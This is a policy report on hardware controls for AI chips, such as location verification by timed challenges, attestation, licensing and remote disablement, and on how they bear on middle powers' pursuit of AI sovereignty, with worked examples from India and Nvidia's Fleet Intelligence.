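# Hardware Controls on AI Chips and the Demand of Middle Powers for AI Sovereignty

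## What the hardware controls are and what AI sovereignty asks for

Hardware controls on AI chips are functions in a chip, its server or its firmware (the low-level code that starts and runs the chip) that serve a policy purpose by reporting on or restricting the chip's use. The technical literature calls them hardware-enabled mechanisms. Most proposals for them come from the United States, whose companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips and whose export law governs who may buy them. India, Brazil, France, South Korea and other buyers want AI sovereignty, the ability to build, run and govern AI on their own territory without another state's permission. These aims can conflict, because a control that lets American officials find or stop a smuggled chip may also let them find or stop a chip that an Indian ministry bought lawfully.

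### The chip and the few firms behind it

An AI chip is a processor specialised for neural networks, which require many multiplications and additions that the chip performs in parallel. Data centres house thousands of these chips and connect them with fast links. Developers use them to train models and then to run the trained models for users, which is called inference. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that rules for AI chips need hardly affect the rest of computing, because high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023.

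Even fewer firms can make AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that chips designed by Nvidia, an American company, supply most of the world's AI computing power. Nvidia has no factories to make them, and TSMC in Taiwan does most of the fabrication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists only Samsung and Intel as other producers at the most advanced level as of 2023. The factories depend on lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch firm. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data. Three companies sell this memory. In the second quarter of 2026, the South Korean firms SK hynix and Samsung took about 50% and 33% of revenue, and the American firm Micron took 18%, according to rounded estimates reported in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026).

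Under American law, an AI chip above a certain performance level needs an export licence for many destinations if it contains American components or was made with American tools or software, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. This covers practically every leading chip, wherever it is made. The United States is therefore the main supplier state, meaning the state whose law governs a chip's export. The host state is the one on whose territory the chip runs.

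Neither exporters nor US officials can reliably tell who holds a chip after delivery. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes days to set up, while investigators can take years to expose one and put it on the US blacklist. Without better information, Washington applies its controls to whole countries, so honest buyers there are restricted too.

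### Where the idea came from

In October 2023 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on chips and, in the same document, asked industry for hardware features that could limit the training of large AI models. Chips with such features might then be exempt from the controls. That possibility explains much of the later interest in these features, because an exemption would let Nvidia sell chips in more places.

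CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the fullest early statement of the idea, came three months later. It proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware was genuine and up to date and, where required, that the chip held a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. RAND, an American research institute, published a study by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues in 2024 with more specific designs. In one of them, Ansari notes, a chip falls to 1% of its performance when its licence expires.

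Hardware controls on AI chips have precedents. Apple's iPhone uses a security module to block unauthorised software, and Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS cites these as proof that the technique can serve a device's owner. It also cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency with a back door that let officials read private data. A foreign buyer considering an American security module has both kinds of precedent in mind and cannot tell from the seller's description which one applies.

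Advocates give the mechanisms three purposes. The most immediate is to catch and deter smuggling. The second is to enforce domestic rules. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump's administration revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the government had to rely on the developers' own counts. The third and most ambitious purpose is to verify international agreements, where rival states could use signed records from each other's chips instead of relying on trust.

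The host state's position depends heavily on which of these purposes the controls serve. In anti-smuggling work it is a place to police, whereas under a treaty it is a party with as good a claim to the evidence as any other. The same circuitry could serve both purposes, but Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, such as tamper-resistant counting of a chip's operations, are the least mature. A middle power will therefore probably encounter anti-smuggling controls before treaty verification.

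### Three things a mechanism can do

Some mechanisms report where a chip is. In location verification, landmark servers, whose locations are known, send the chip timed challenges. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. Location verification is the subject of the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025. Ansari rates the software version of this method as achievable in the near term.

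Other controls prove what a chip is running. The chip produces an attestation, a statement about its identity and software, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer fused into the chip. A verifier, which may be a customer, a company or a government, checks the signature and decides whether to accept the statement. Cloud companies already sell a version of this as confidential computing, which protects a customer's work from the operator of the machine. With further development, attestation might let a laboratory prove how much computation a training run used without handing over the model or the data.

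The remaining mechanisms restrict use. Offline licensing lets a chip work only while it holds a signed licence for a set amount of computation or time. Bandwidth limits stop an owner from joining more than a fixed number of chips into one fast cluster, which makes it harder to train the largest models. Remote disablement, commonly called a kill switch, stops or slows a chip on an outside command.

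Ansari similarly sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, but these categories overlap, so what a mechanism can do to the chip's owner is a better guide than its name. Under verification, for example, the list includes a scheme in which the chip slows or halts unless a regulator periodically renews its certificate. An engineer may reasonably call this verification, since the chip proves that it holds a valid certificate, but it also lets the regulator shut off the owner's chip. Location checks can also become enforcement if a designer makes the chip stop working whenever it fails to prove where it is.

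### Sovereignty by degrees

"Middle power" is a loose term. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) contrasts middle powers with two AI superpowers, the United States and China, and some writers also apply the term to small states. It is more useful when limited to states that have real economic or diplomatic weight but control neither the leading AI models nor the leading AI chips. South Korea counts as a middle power in this sense even though its firms sell about four-fifths of the memory the chips need to work, because its government does not decide who may buy the finished chips.

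*Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint report of the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, defines AI sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about critical AI infrastructure. It concludes that almost no country can be completely self-sufficient, because there are choke points in minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models and talent. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies, reduces the worst, and spreads the rest over several partners. TSMC, Google and Microsoft donate to Brookings, and advice to keep trading suits all three. But Chatham House reached the same conclusion about self-sufficiency in the same month, and applied it to the superpowers too.

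Tanner and colleagues place India with Japan and the United Kingdom among the "stack builders", countries strong in several layers of AI but not in all. Their entry for the European Union is more relevant here, because its members lead in every layer except computing hardware, which is where the control mechanisms are.

Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, turn the idea of a continuum into algebra. (Both work for Accenture, a consultancy, and write in a personal capacity.) A country's sovereignty, S, is a weighted sum of four capacities, each between 0 and 1:

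S = w₁D + w₂C + w₃M + w₄N

D stands for control of data, C for computing infrastructure, M for control of models, and N for norms, meaning how well the country's AI reflects its languages, values and priorities. The weights add up to 1 and reflect how much a government cares about each. Spending raises each capacity with diminishing returns. Models also gain a bonus, θDC, where θ measures how strongly data and computing reinforce each other. Because D and C are multiplied, a country with excellent data but no chips gets no bonus.

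The model then adds openness to foreign technology, O, which brings benefits that taper off and an exposure cost that rises steadily. The best level is

O* = (1 − α)g/(λp) − 1/k

within the limits of 0 (autarky) and 1 (full openness). Here α is the weight a government puts on sovereignty as against openness, g and k set the size and shape of the benefits, p is the cost of exposure and λ the government's sensitivity to it. Singh and Sengupta infer that either extreme is rarely the best choice. The algebra alone does not establish that. It recommends autarky whenever λp is at least (1 − α)gk, and how often that happens depends on numbers nobody has measured. What the formula does capture is the direction: the more a government fears exposure, the less foreign technology it should want.

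The model has a larger gap in how it treats hardware controls, because computing capacity, C, depends only on how much a country spends and how well it spends it. Chips that a foreign official can switch off therefore count as much as chips that no one can. Suppose the four weights are equal, D and N are 0.8, C is 0.6, spending on models contributes 0.3 to M, and θ is 0.5. Sovereignty, S, is then about 0.69. If a supplier disables the chips, C falls to zero, the bonus to M disappears, and S drops by nearly a third to about 0.48, even though the country has changed none of its own policies.

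*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, separately considers how much AI computing a country has on its territory, the nationality of the data centres' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors. India's public computing programme, for example, can spend money to increase domestic computing and domestic ownership while still relying on the same foreign chip vendors. Commercial "sovereign AI" packages have a similar limit. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveyed products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and others, and found that they increase domestic control but often only rearrange a country's dependence.

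### Four questions to put to any mechanism

How much power a mechanism moves from the host state to the supplier state depends on four things.

Hardware controls differ in what information a chip reports and who receives it. The chip may report only its rough distance from a server, or it may report the size and type of the work it is doing. The recipient may be the owner, the manufacturer, a foreign government or an international body.

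Who can stop the chip? Anyone who can command it to shut down can. If the chip needs a new licence every month, whoever issues the licences can also stop it by not issuing the next one.

A chip's cryptographic keys determine whose signature it will accept, so the owners of two identical chips can be in opposite positions depending on who holds the keys. *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024) reported that under the original CNAS proposal, the licences could come from either a government or an international regulator. These would be very different arrangements for India.

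A host that cannot inspect a chip's circuitry and firmware has little reason to rely on a supplier's promise that the chip sends only a location signal and has no hidden off-switch. The Clipper chip is still a reason to want such inspections.

A state can reasonably take different positions on controls that monitor chips and controls that disable them. The nearest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors count nuclear material in states that have agreed to admit them, but which has no power to shut down a reactor remotely. Ansari contrasts this with remote disablement of chips, which would concentrate leverage in one government, and judges the main objection to disablement to be political rather than technical.

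Stopping a chip remotely can harm the host more than reporting its location, which gives away some information. If hospitals, banks or the army rely on a service the chip runs, the damage begins at once. A supplier that sees something it dislikes in a location report still has to complain, negotiate or impose a penalty, and the host can respond at each step. A remote stop lets the supplier impose the penalty before any negotiation. Even if the supplier never uses the switch, a government that knows its computing could be shut off during a trade dispute may give way before anyone mentions chips.

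Remote disablement is a much bigger power than the United States' existing ability to refuse export licences, because it can shut down chips a country already has. An export ban stops only future deliveries. The chips already in the country's data centres keep working, often for years, while the government looks for other suppliers. The fear of being cut off is current, and Tanner and colleagues list export controls, tariffs and American threats over Greenland among the reasons why even allies now doubt the dependability of US technology.

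Monitoring also carries risks for the host country. A defence ministry may not want any foreign server to know roughly where its chips are, and detailed reports on workloads could expose commercial or military plans. Monitoring can also be a first step towards disabling chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that reliable location reports could allow continued sales to third countries because someone could find diverted chips and deactivate them in the countries under export control. A host that accepts the reports therefore needs to know what actions they may lead to. Chatham House advises middle powers that align with a superpower to get written agreements that guarantee access and name the conditions under which the supplier may suspend it.

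## Location verification: how a chip shows where it is

Location verification is the hardware control closest to everyday use. A quick reply to a landmark server proves that a chip is nearby, so an American official could check the location of a chip in India without sending anyone there or learning what the chip is computing. How much a host state gives up by allowing this depends on who runs the server and what other data the chip sends with its reply.

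### The timed challenge

Later proposals build on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. The basic exchange has four steps.

1. A landmark server generates a random number, called the challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its device key, a secret key that no other chip has, and sends the result back.
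3. The server stops the clock and checks that the signature came from the right chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

A smuggler cannot predict the random number, so they cannot prepare the signed answer in advance and leave it on a computer near the server. The signature also stops another chip from answering in the first one's place.

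The conversion uses the speed of light in optical fibre, about 200 km per millisecond, which is two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. In a round trip of t milliseconds the signal covers the distance twice, so the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

D = 200 × t/2 = 100t

Suppose an owner has registered a chip at a site near Mumbai, and the chip responds to a Mumbai landmark in 2 ms. The chip is then within 200 km of the landmark, an area that covers parts of western India and the Arabian Sea. A chip in Shenzhen, about 4,285 km away, would need at least 42.8 ms to respond.

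Indian officials have their own reasons to care about such a test. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Because Moscow is about 5,000 km from Mumbai, a chip in Moscow would take at least 50 ms to respond to a signal from Mumbai.

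The measured response time also includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature. Each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the circle's radius. The server cannot safely subtract this time, because an owner with a faster way of signing could then make the chip appear closer than it is.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a nearby chip can also reply slowly. IAPS found that a message's round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms on average, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. For a reply that takes 356 ms, the formula shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km of the server. That covers the whole Earth, since no two places are much more than 20,000 km apart.

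Both IAPS and O'Gara and colleagues propose that when a chip's reply is too slow to rule out a forbidden location, the regulator should treat the chip as though it might be there. This makes it pointless for a smuggler to slow the replies down on purpose. But an honest owner with a poor internet connection would have to prove some other way that the chip is not in a forbidden location, and poor connections are more common in some parts of the world than in others.

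Radio and satellite links can be faster than fibre, so a cautious regulator might use a stricter test based on the speed of light in a vacuum, which no technology can exceed. The formula then becomes 150t. This places the Mumbai chip within 300 km of the landmark, and a chip in Shenzhen could not respond in under 28.6 ms. But when IAPS tried this test with real network timings, chips near a landmark often responded too slowly to prove they were close, perhaps in more than half of cases.

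### Overlapping circles and slow networks

One landmark places the chip inside a circle, and a second narrows its location to where the two circles overlap. If a chip in Solapur, a city between Mumbai and Hyderabad, answers a Mumbai landmark in 4 ms and a Hyderabad landmark in 3 ms, it is within 400 km of the first and 300 km of the second. The two cities are about 620 km apart, so the overlap is a lens about 80 km wide and 320 km long. A third landmark to the north or south would shorten the lens.

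If network delay adds 2 ms to each reply, the circles grow to radii of 600 km and 500 km, and the lens where they overlap grows to about 480 km by 900 km, although the chip has not moved. Such delays are ordinary because internet traffic follows commercial agreements between networks and seldom takes the shortest path. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that passed through Stockholm twice and Munich once, travelling 11,050 km between cities 7,500 km apart.

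Engineers can estimate a chip's location more precisely by measuring how long messages usually take between known points and correcting for that delay. O'Gara and colleagues review several ways to do this, including one that uses past data from each landmark to find the chip's most probable location. The corrected estimate is less certain than the formula's limit, which is set by physics, because it is accurate only if the chip's connection is as slow as its neighbours'. An owner with an unusually fast private line could make a chip look closer to a landmark than it is.

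Published accuracy figures differ widely, partly for this reason. IAPS puts the error of timing methods at about 10 km to 1,000 km, and cites one recent algorithm with a median error under 10 km where landmarks are plentiful. It notes that most of that academic work does not consider an owner who is trying to cheat. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to tell nearby data centres apart. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants location checks to be mandatory, gives a figure of about 50 miles (80 km).

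For anti-smuggling work, the regulator only has to show that a chip is outside a forbidden country, which is easier the farther away that country is. The exact figure therefore often matters less than this distance. The table is based on the fibre formula and a landmark in the same city as the chip. Its first three distances are round numbers.

| Where the chip should be | Place to rule out | Distance | Reply must take less than |
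|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms |
| Delhi | Nearest Chinese-held territory | 350 km | 3.5 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms |
| Mumbai | Shenzhen, China | 4,285 km | 42.8 ms |

IAPS expects that South America, Africa and Western Europe would each need only a few landmarks, while East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need one for each major city or subregion.

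Satellite navigation is an alternative, and GPS can be accurate to about three metres, but a receiver needs a clear view of the sky, which a chip inside a steel rack does not have. Researchers have also built equipment for about $200 that can fake the GPS signal. Newer satellite services authenticate their signals, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest using them at sites close to a controlled country, where the owner would have to install an antenna.

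### From a prototype to 100,000 chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a rudimentary version of the timed challenge has worked on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from the older Hopper generation. It estimates that a full system would cost under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. These figures come from IAPS, where Grunewald works, so the paper does not independently confirm them. Even if the actual costs were several times higher, they would be small for a company of Nvidia's size.

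Nvidia built its own location verification software in 2025 and showed it privately. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* describes it as an optional update that could indicate which country a chip was in. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, the software measures the delay to Nvidia's own servers. Nvidia therefore in effect runs the landmarks used to locate the chip.

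The resulting product is Fleet Intelligence, an opt-in service that Nvidia announced in December 2025 for companies monitoring large numbers of chips. Nvidia marketed it as a way to find failing parts and wasted capacity. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent reads data from the chips and the server and streams it to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can view the whole fleet on a dashboard. According to Nvidia's documentation (2026), the agent collects the chips' power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory and level of use. It also records the server's disk and network activity, drivers and containers (the packages in which software runs). Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence* adds that the agent only reads data and does not change the server's settings.

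This flow is also used to locate chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses the server data and the communication delay to judge whether a chip is at an authorised site.

Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that outsiders can audit it. An Indian data-centre operator, for example, can see which measurements the agent sends out. But the published code covers only the customer's end. Nvidia owns the service that receives, stores and analyses the data, and runs it on its own cloud, where a foreign operator cannot inspect it in the same way.

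Until recently, the American chip industry disputed that location verification was practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Nvidia did not comment on his account, though its later conduct supports it. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require neoclouds (specialised companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify where their chips are.

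By then the tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). Nvidia has not said how many chips it has sold in total, so the share it covers is unknown. By comparison, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of the CSET researchers, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

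Verifiers also get weaker evidence from older chips. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* lists Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems as compatible, but Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia supports the signed self-reports only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Customers with Hopper machines therefore get the dashboard without the signed self-reports. The prototype on the H100, a Hopper chip, suggests that the chip itself is not the obstacle.

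### What timing cannot establish

Timed replies can expose a smuggler who moves a chip, but they don't identify who is using it. A company in China can rent a chip in Singapore over the internet, and every timed reply will correctly place the chip in Singapore. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* made this objection in May 2025 and also claimed that tracking could not work at scale. Fleet Intelligence has since weakened the claim about scale, but the objection about remote use still holds.

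A server can't time a chip's response until someone has installed the chip, switched it on and connected it to a network. This leaves a blind spot between export and installation, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, and a good deal of diversion happens in that period. A chip that never responds might be in Shenzhen, but it might also be in a warehouse or broken.

Some data centres, which may include military ones, are disconnected from outside networks for security. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for location verification. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund proposes periodic on-site audits of these data centres. In India, the audits would cover some of the chips the government would least want foreigners to visit.

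The exchange shows that whatever holds the secret key is near the landmark, so it verifies the chip's location only if the chip has kept its key secret. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead, and in small tests their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy. It may be less accurate in a fleet of 100,000, where many more chips could resemble each other.

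A failed location check gives investigators a lead but does not prove a crime. Advocates of the method mostly accept this. IAPS compares it to an email spam filter, which is worth having even though determined senders get through.

### Inspectors, cameras and trackers

The older way to verify a chip's location is to inspect it in person. Inspectors check a random sample of serial numbers against the labels in the racks and photograph what they find. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective, but it is slow and expensive, and a well-prepared host can stage what the inspectors see. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server maker, over an alleged scheme of this kind. According to the indictment, the inspectors saw non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, while the real machines had already gone to China.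 One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm.

A timed challenge would have exposed the replicas, because they have no key to sign with. Avellar and Grunewald suggest much the same combination, in which the inspector reads the serial numbers and then has a powered-on chip confirm its identity cryptographically.

CSET's researchers compared five approaches: physical inspections, inspections by post, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. Tavenner reports that they required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and that only physical inspections and timed challenges met all four standards. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed challenges did. This makes sense because each additional inspection requires travel, while an additional timed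 challenge costs almost nothing. The researchers would still keep inspectors to follow up on suspicious results.

Avellar and Grunewald rate two of the methods that CSET rejected more favourably. In a video inspection, staff walk through the data centre with a camera while a distant auditor tells them where to point it. Because software can now generate convincing live video, the auditor gives unpredictable instructions, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. In a return request, officials pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, which is too little time to get a chip from Shenzhen to Delhi, for example. The burden on the data centre is light, since technicians already replace faulty chips (about 0.45% a year in one study of 1,056 chips).

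The burden on the government could be heavier. An Indian ministry that had to take its own chips to the American embassy on two days' notice would find the request humiliating, and would face criticism from the opposition in parliament. Avellar and Grunewald rate these methods by how much access they require, so they class timing as "not invasive" and on-site inspection as invasive. A host state may rank them differently. An inspection has a beginning and an end, and the host can send its own officials to watch or refuse the inspectors visas. An agent that streams data to another country all day requires no visit, but it gives the host no similar opportunity to object.

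Shipment trackers can locate chips while they are in their crates, a period that timing misses. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in shipments of advanced chips they thought likely to be diverted. Of all these methods, trackers are the least acceptable to a buyer, who has not agreed to them and cannot check what they transmit.

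### What a host gives away

A single location report shows roughly where a chip is, such as somewhere in western India, but not what it is being used for. Reports from all of a country's chips would let a foreign government see where the large clusters are, how fast they are growing and which ones have stopped responding. IAPS lists this among the uses of location data, and suggests that regulators could detect a large cluster in a region and roughly estimate the size of the model its owner is training.

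Besides location, Fleet Intelligence sends an hour-by-hour record of how hard each chip is working. The record does not include the model or the data, but it shows when a big job starts and how long it lasts. Preventing smuggling does not require this information. Avellar and Grunewald describe a leaner arrangement, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that enforces export controls, periodically asks an owner to have its chips answer the nearest landmark. A state negotiating over location checks could reasonably accept the timed replies and refuse the rest. It would also want to settle who else may see the replies, because, as Voltgrid News notes, Nvidia has not said whether BIS will get Fleet Intelligence data outside its audits.

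IAPS uses the term "region locking" for a shutdown triggered by a failed location check. If a chip also has this feature, a broken undersea cable or a landmark server that is down for repairs could disable a lawful data centre. A host that accepts location checks therefore has good reason to rule out region locking.

The keys are less of a worry here than in other mechanisms, because the chip uses its key only to sign a reply. Control of the landmarks matters more, because whoever runs them times the chip's replies and can falsify its location by reporting a false time. IAPS cites an experiment in which an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a device's apparent position by about 700 km. A supplier state will therefore hesitate to rely on servers that the host could tamper with, and the host has the same reason to distrust servers run by the supplier.

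The host country has some leverage in that dispute. A reply can prove that a chip is within 32 km of a landmark server only if the server is that close, so the most useful servers for checking chips in Mumbai have to be in or around the city, under Indian law and on Indian power. The United States cannot get precise results there without India's consent, and India could ask to run some of the landmarks in return.

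## Attestation: how a chip proves what it is running

In attestation, a chip uses its secret key to sign a message describing the firmware it has loaded and the settings it is running under. A hospital in Chennai could use this to check a rented chip before sending it patient records, and the technology to do so is already on sale. A treaty body could also use attestation to check what a data centre has trained, but nobody has finished developing the technology for that.

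### From a fused key to a signed report

Attestation on Nvidia's data-centre chips takes five steps.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into the chip. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host machine.
2. Nvidia issues a certificate, a signed statement that the chip holding this key is a genuine Nvidia product. A higher Nvidia certificate vouches for that one, and so on up to the company's root certificate.
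3. When the chip starts, it runs only firmware that carries the maker's signature, a safeguard known as secure boot. It also measures what it loads by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
4. As in a location check, a verifier sends the chip a random number. The chip returns a report containing this number and the measurements, signed with a key that traces back to the fused one.
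5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, asks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them, and compares the measurements with approved values.

The security study *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) counts five certificates in this chain, two stored on the chip and three supplied by Nvidia's driver. Nvidia also generates the approved values when it builds each version of its driver and firmware, and then signs those values. They cover the chip's hardware configuration, its firmware, its state during and after start-up, and the low-level code that the driver loads.

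A pass therefore means that the chip is genuine and is running what Nvidia released. Firmware with a hidden function would also pass if Nvidia had signed it. The attestation report also doesn't establish where the chip is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tries to avoid both limits without using a key from the maker. It recognises a card from small differences in its memory timing and ties it to a place on the network. But its method is for people who rent consumer cards, and Nvidia's own chain remains standard in data centres.

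### Confidential computing on Nvidia's chips

Nvidia sells attestation as part of confidential computing, but the AI chip cannot protect a customer's work alone. It needs a server processor with a similar feature, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. *C8s* (2026) describes that processor as the anchor of trust for the whole system. A state that relies on confidential computing depends on the keys of two American companies, Nvidia and the processor's maker.

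The server processor sets up a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the operator cannot read. The hardware encrypts data passing between this virtual machine and the AI chip. The Chennai hospital would keep its records encrypted and release the decryption key to the virtual machine only after a verifier had approved the reports from both the server processor and the AI chip.

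On its Blackwell chips, Nvidia can extend the protection across up to eight AI chips in one server by encrypting the links between them. The protection reduces speed only slightly. Nvidia advertises up to 98% of normal performance, and in its own tests with a large language model, throughput fell by 1% to 7.5%.

*CloakLM* (2026) explains that the chip only controls which code may read its high-bandwidth memory, although *C8s* describes this protection as extending memory encryption to the AI chip. The model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are stored there unencrypted because decrypting them at every step would slow the chip too much. Controlling access is enough against a dishonest administrator working through software, but it is less reassuring against someone who can open the server.

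### Who checks the report

By default, Nvidia verifies the chip's report. Its Remote Attestation Service receives the report over the internet, compares it with the approved values and returns a signed pass or fail. Nvidia announced that customers would need an account and an access key for its attestation services from 15 August 2025. Its licence terms of September 2026 require a paid licence for commercial use.

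A customer or a state can run its own verifier in one of two ways. The simpler is a local verifier, a program on the customer's machine that does the comparison itself. Nvidia's *Integration Options* says this needs no network connection once installed. But Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that it still uses two Nvidia cloud services, one for the approved values and one for the status of certificates. Switching to another company's verifier does not remove the dependence, since Intel's local option gets the same two things from Nvidia.

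The other way is Trust Outpost, which Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends for strict data sovereignty and for sites with no outside connection. It stores copies of Nvidia's approved values and certificate statuses on the customer's premises. An Indian defence laboratory could use it to check its chips without contacting Nvidia each time. But the laboratory would first need an agreement with Nvidia, and the copies go out of date. According to Nvidia's *API Documentation*, each certificate status includes the time Nvidia's service generated it, so the laboratory would have to decide how old a status it would accept.

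Running the verifier therefore gives a state control over the comparison and over what happens after a failure, but Nvidia still decides which chips are genuine, which firmware is acceptable and which certificates are no longer valid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a chip maker could hand the authority to approve firmware to a verifier chosen by the parties, by revoking the maker's own approval keys.

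### From the chip's identity to its work

An ordinary attestation report does not show whether the chip later trained a language model or forecast the weather. To enforce a rule about AI, a verifier needs evidence of what the chip computed. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between measuring how much computation was done, telling AI work from other work, and verifying facts about a particular model or dataset.

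Nvidia's H100 already contains counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, so counting looks easiest. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat, because Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can reach them. One alternative is a separate processor in a sealed enclosure that monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. Another is to spread 10,000 small metering blocks across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave room for defences against tampering. The blocks can also halt the chip, so they can limit usage as well as measure it.

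Methods for telling AI training from other computing work well when the chips' owner cooperates. Ansari cites classifiers that used signs such as power draw and network traffic to identify training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on an owner who disguises the work, for example by adding pointless calculations.

*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a working prototype for attesting facts about a particular model, built from an Intel processor with TDX and an Nvidia H100. Software inside the protected machine computes hashes of the data, the model and the results, and the processor includes them in its signed report. The verifier sees the hashes but not the weights or the data. If a safety institute has tested a model and recorded its hash, a regulator can later confirm that a company is running that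 same model.

Large datasets do not fit in protected memory, and training software reads their records in random order. The prototype therefore turns each record into a number and multiplies these numbers together, keeping only the remainder after division by a very large prime. The result is the same in any order, just as 3 × 5 equals 5 × 3, but it changes if the operator replaces a record.

The time a proof adds, relative to the work itself, depends mainly on how much work the proof covers. When Chantasantitam and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, the proof added about 24 minutes to a 6.7-hour run, or only a few seconds if the whole dataset fitted in protected memory. With an eight-billion-parameter model, answering one prompt took 43 seconds with a proof and 15 without. The measurements took about the same 28 seconds for a whole chat session, which therefore rose only from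 227 to 256 seconds.

A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the chip. It shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, so a middle power would not have to rely on Nvidia's or Intel's keys. But Chantasantitam and colleagues cite a figure of about 15 minutes to verify one training step of VGG11, a modest image-recognition network. At that rate, verifying 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

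### Proving that a run stayed under a limit

The prototype can prove that a certain computation took place, but a limit on training requires proving that no further computation took place, which is much harder.

Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^26 operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. A cluster of 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about 290 days. If the operator trains for 400 days, the run uses about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. But if the operator submits accurate readings with genuine signatures from only 7,000 of the chips, the total is about 9.7 × 10^25, and the run appears legal.

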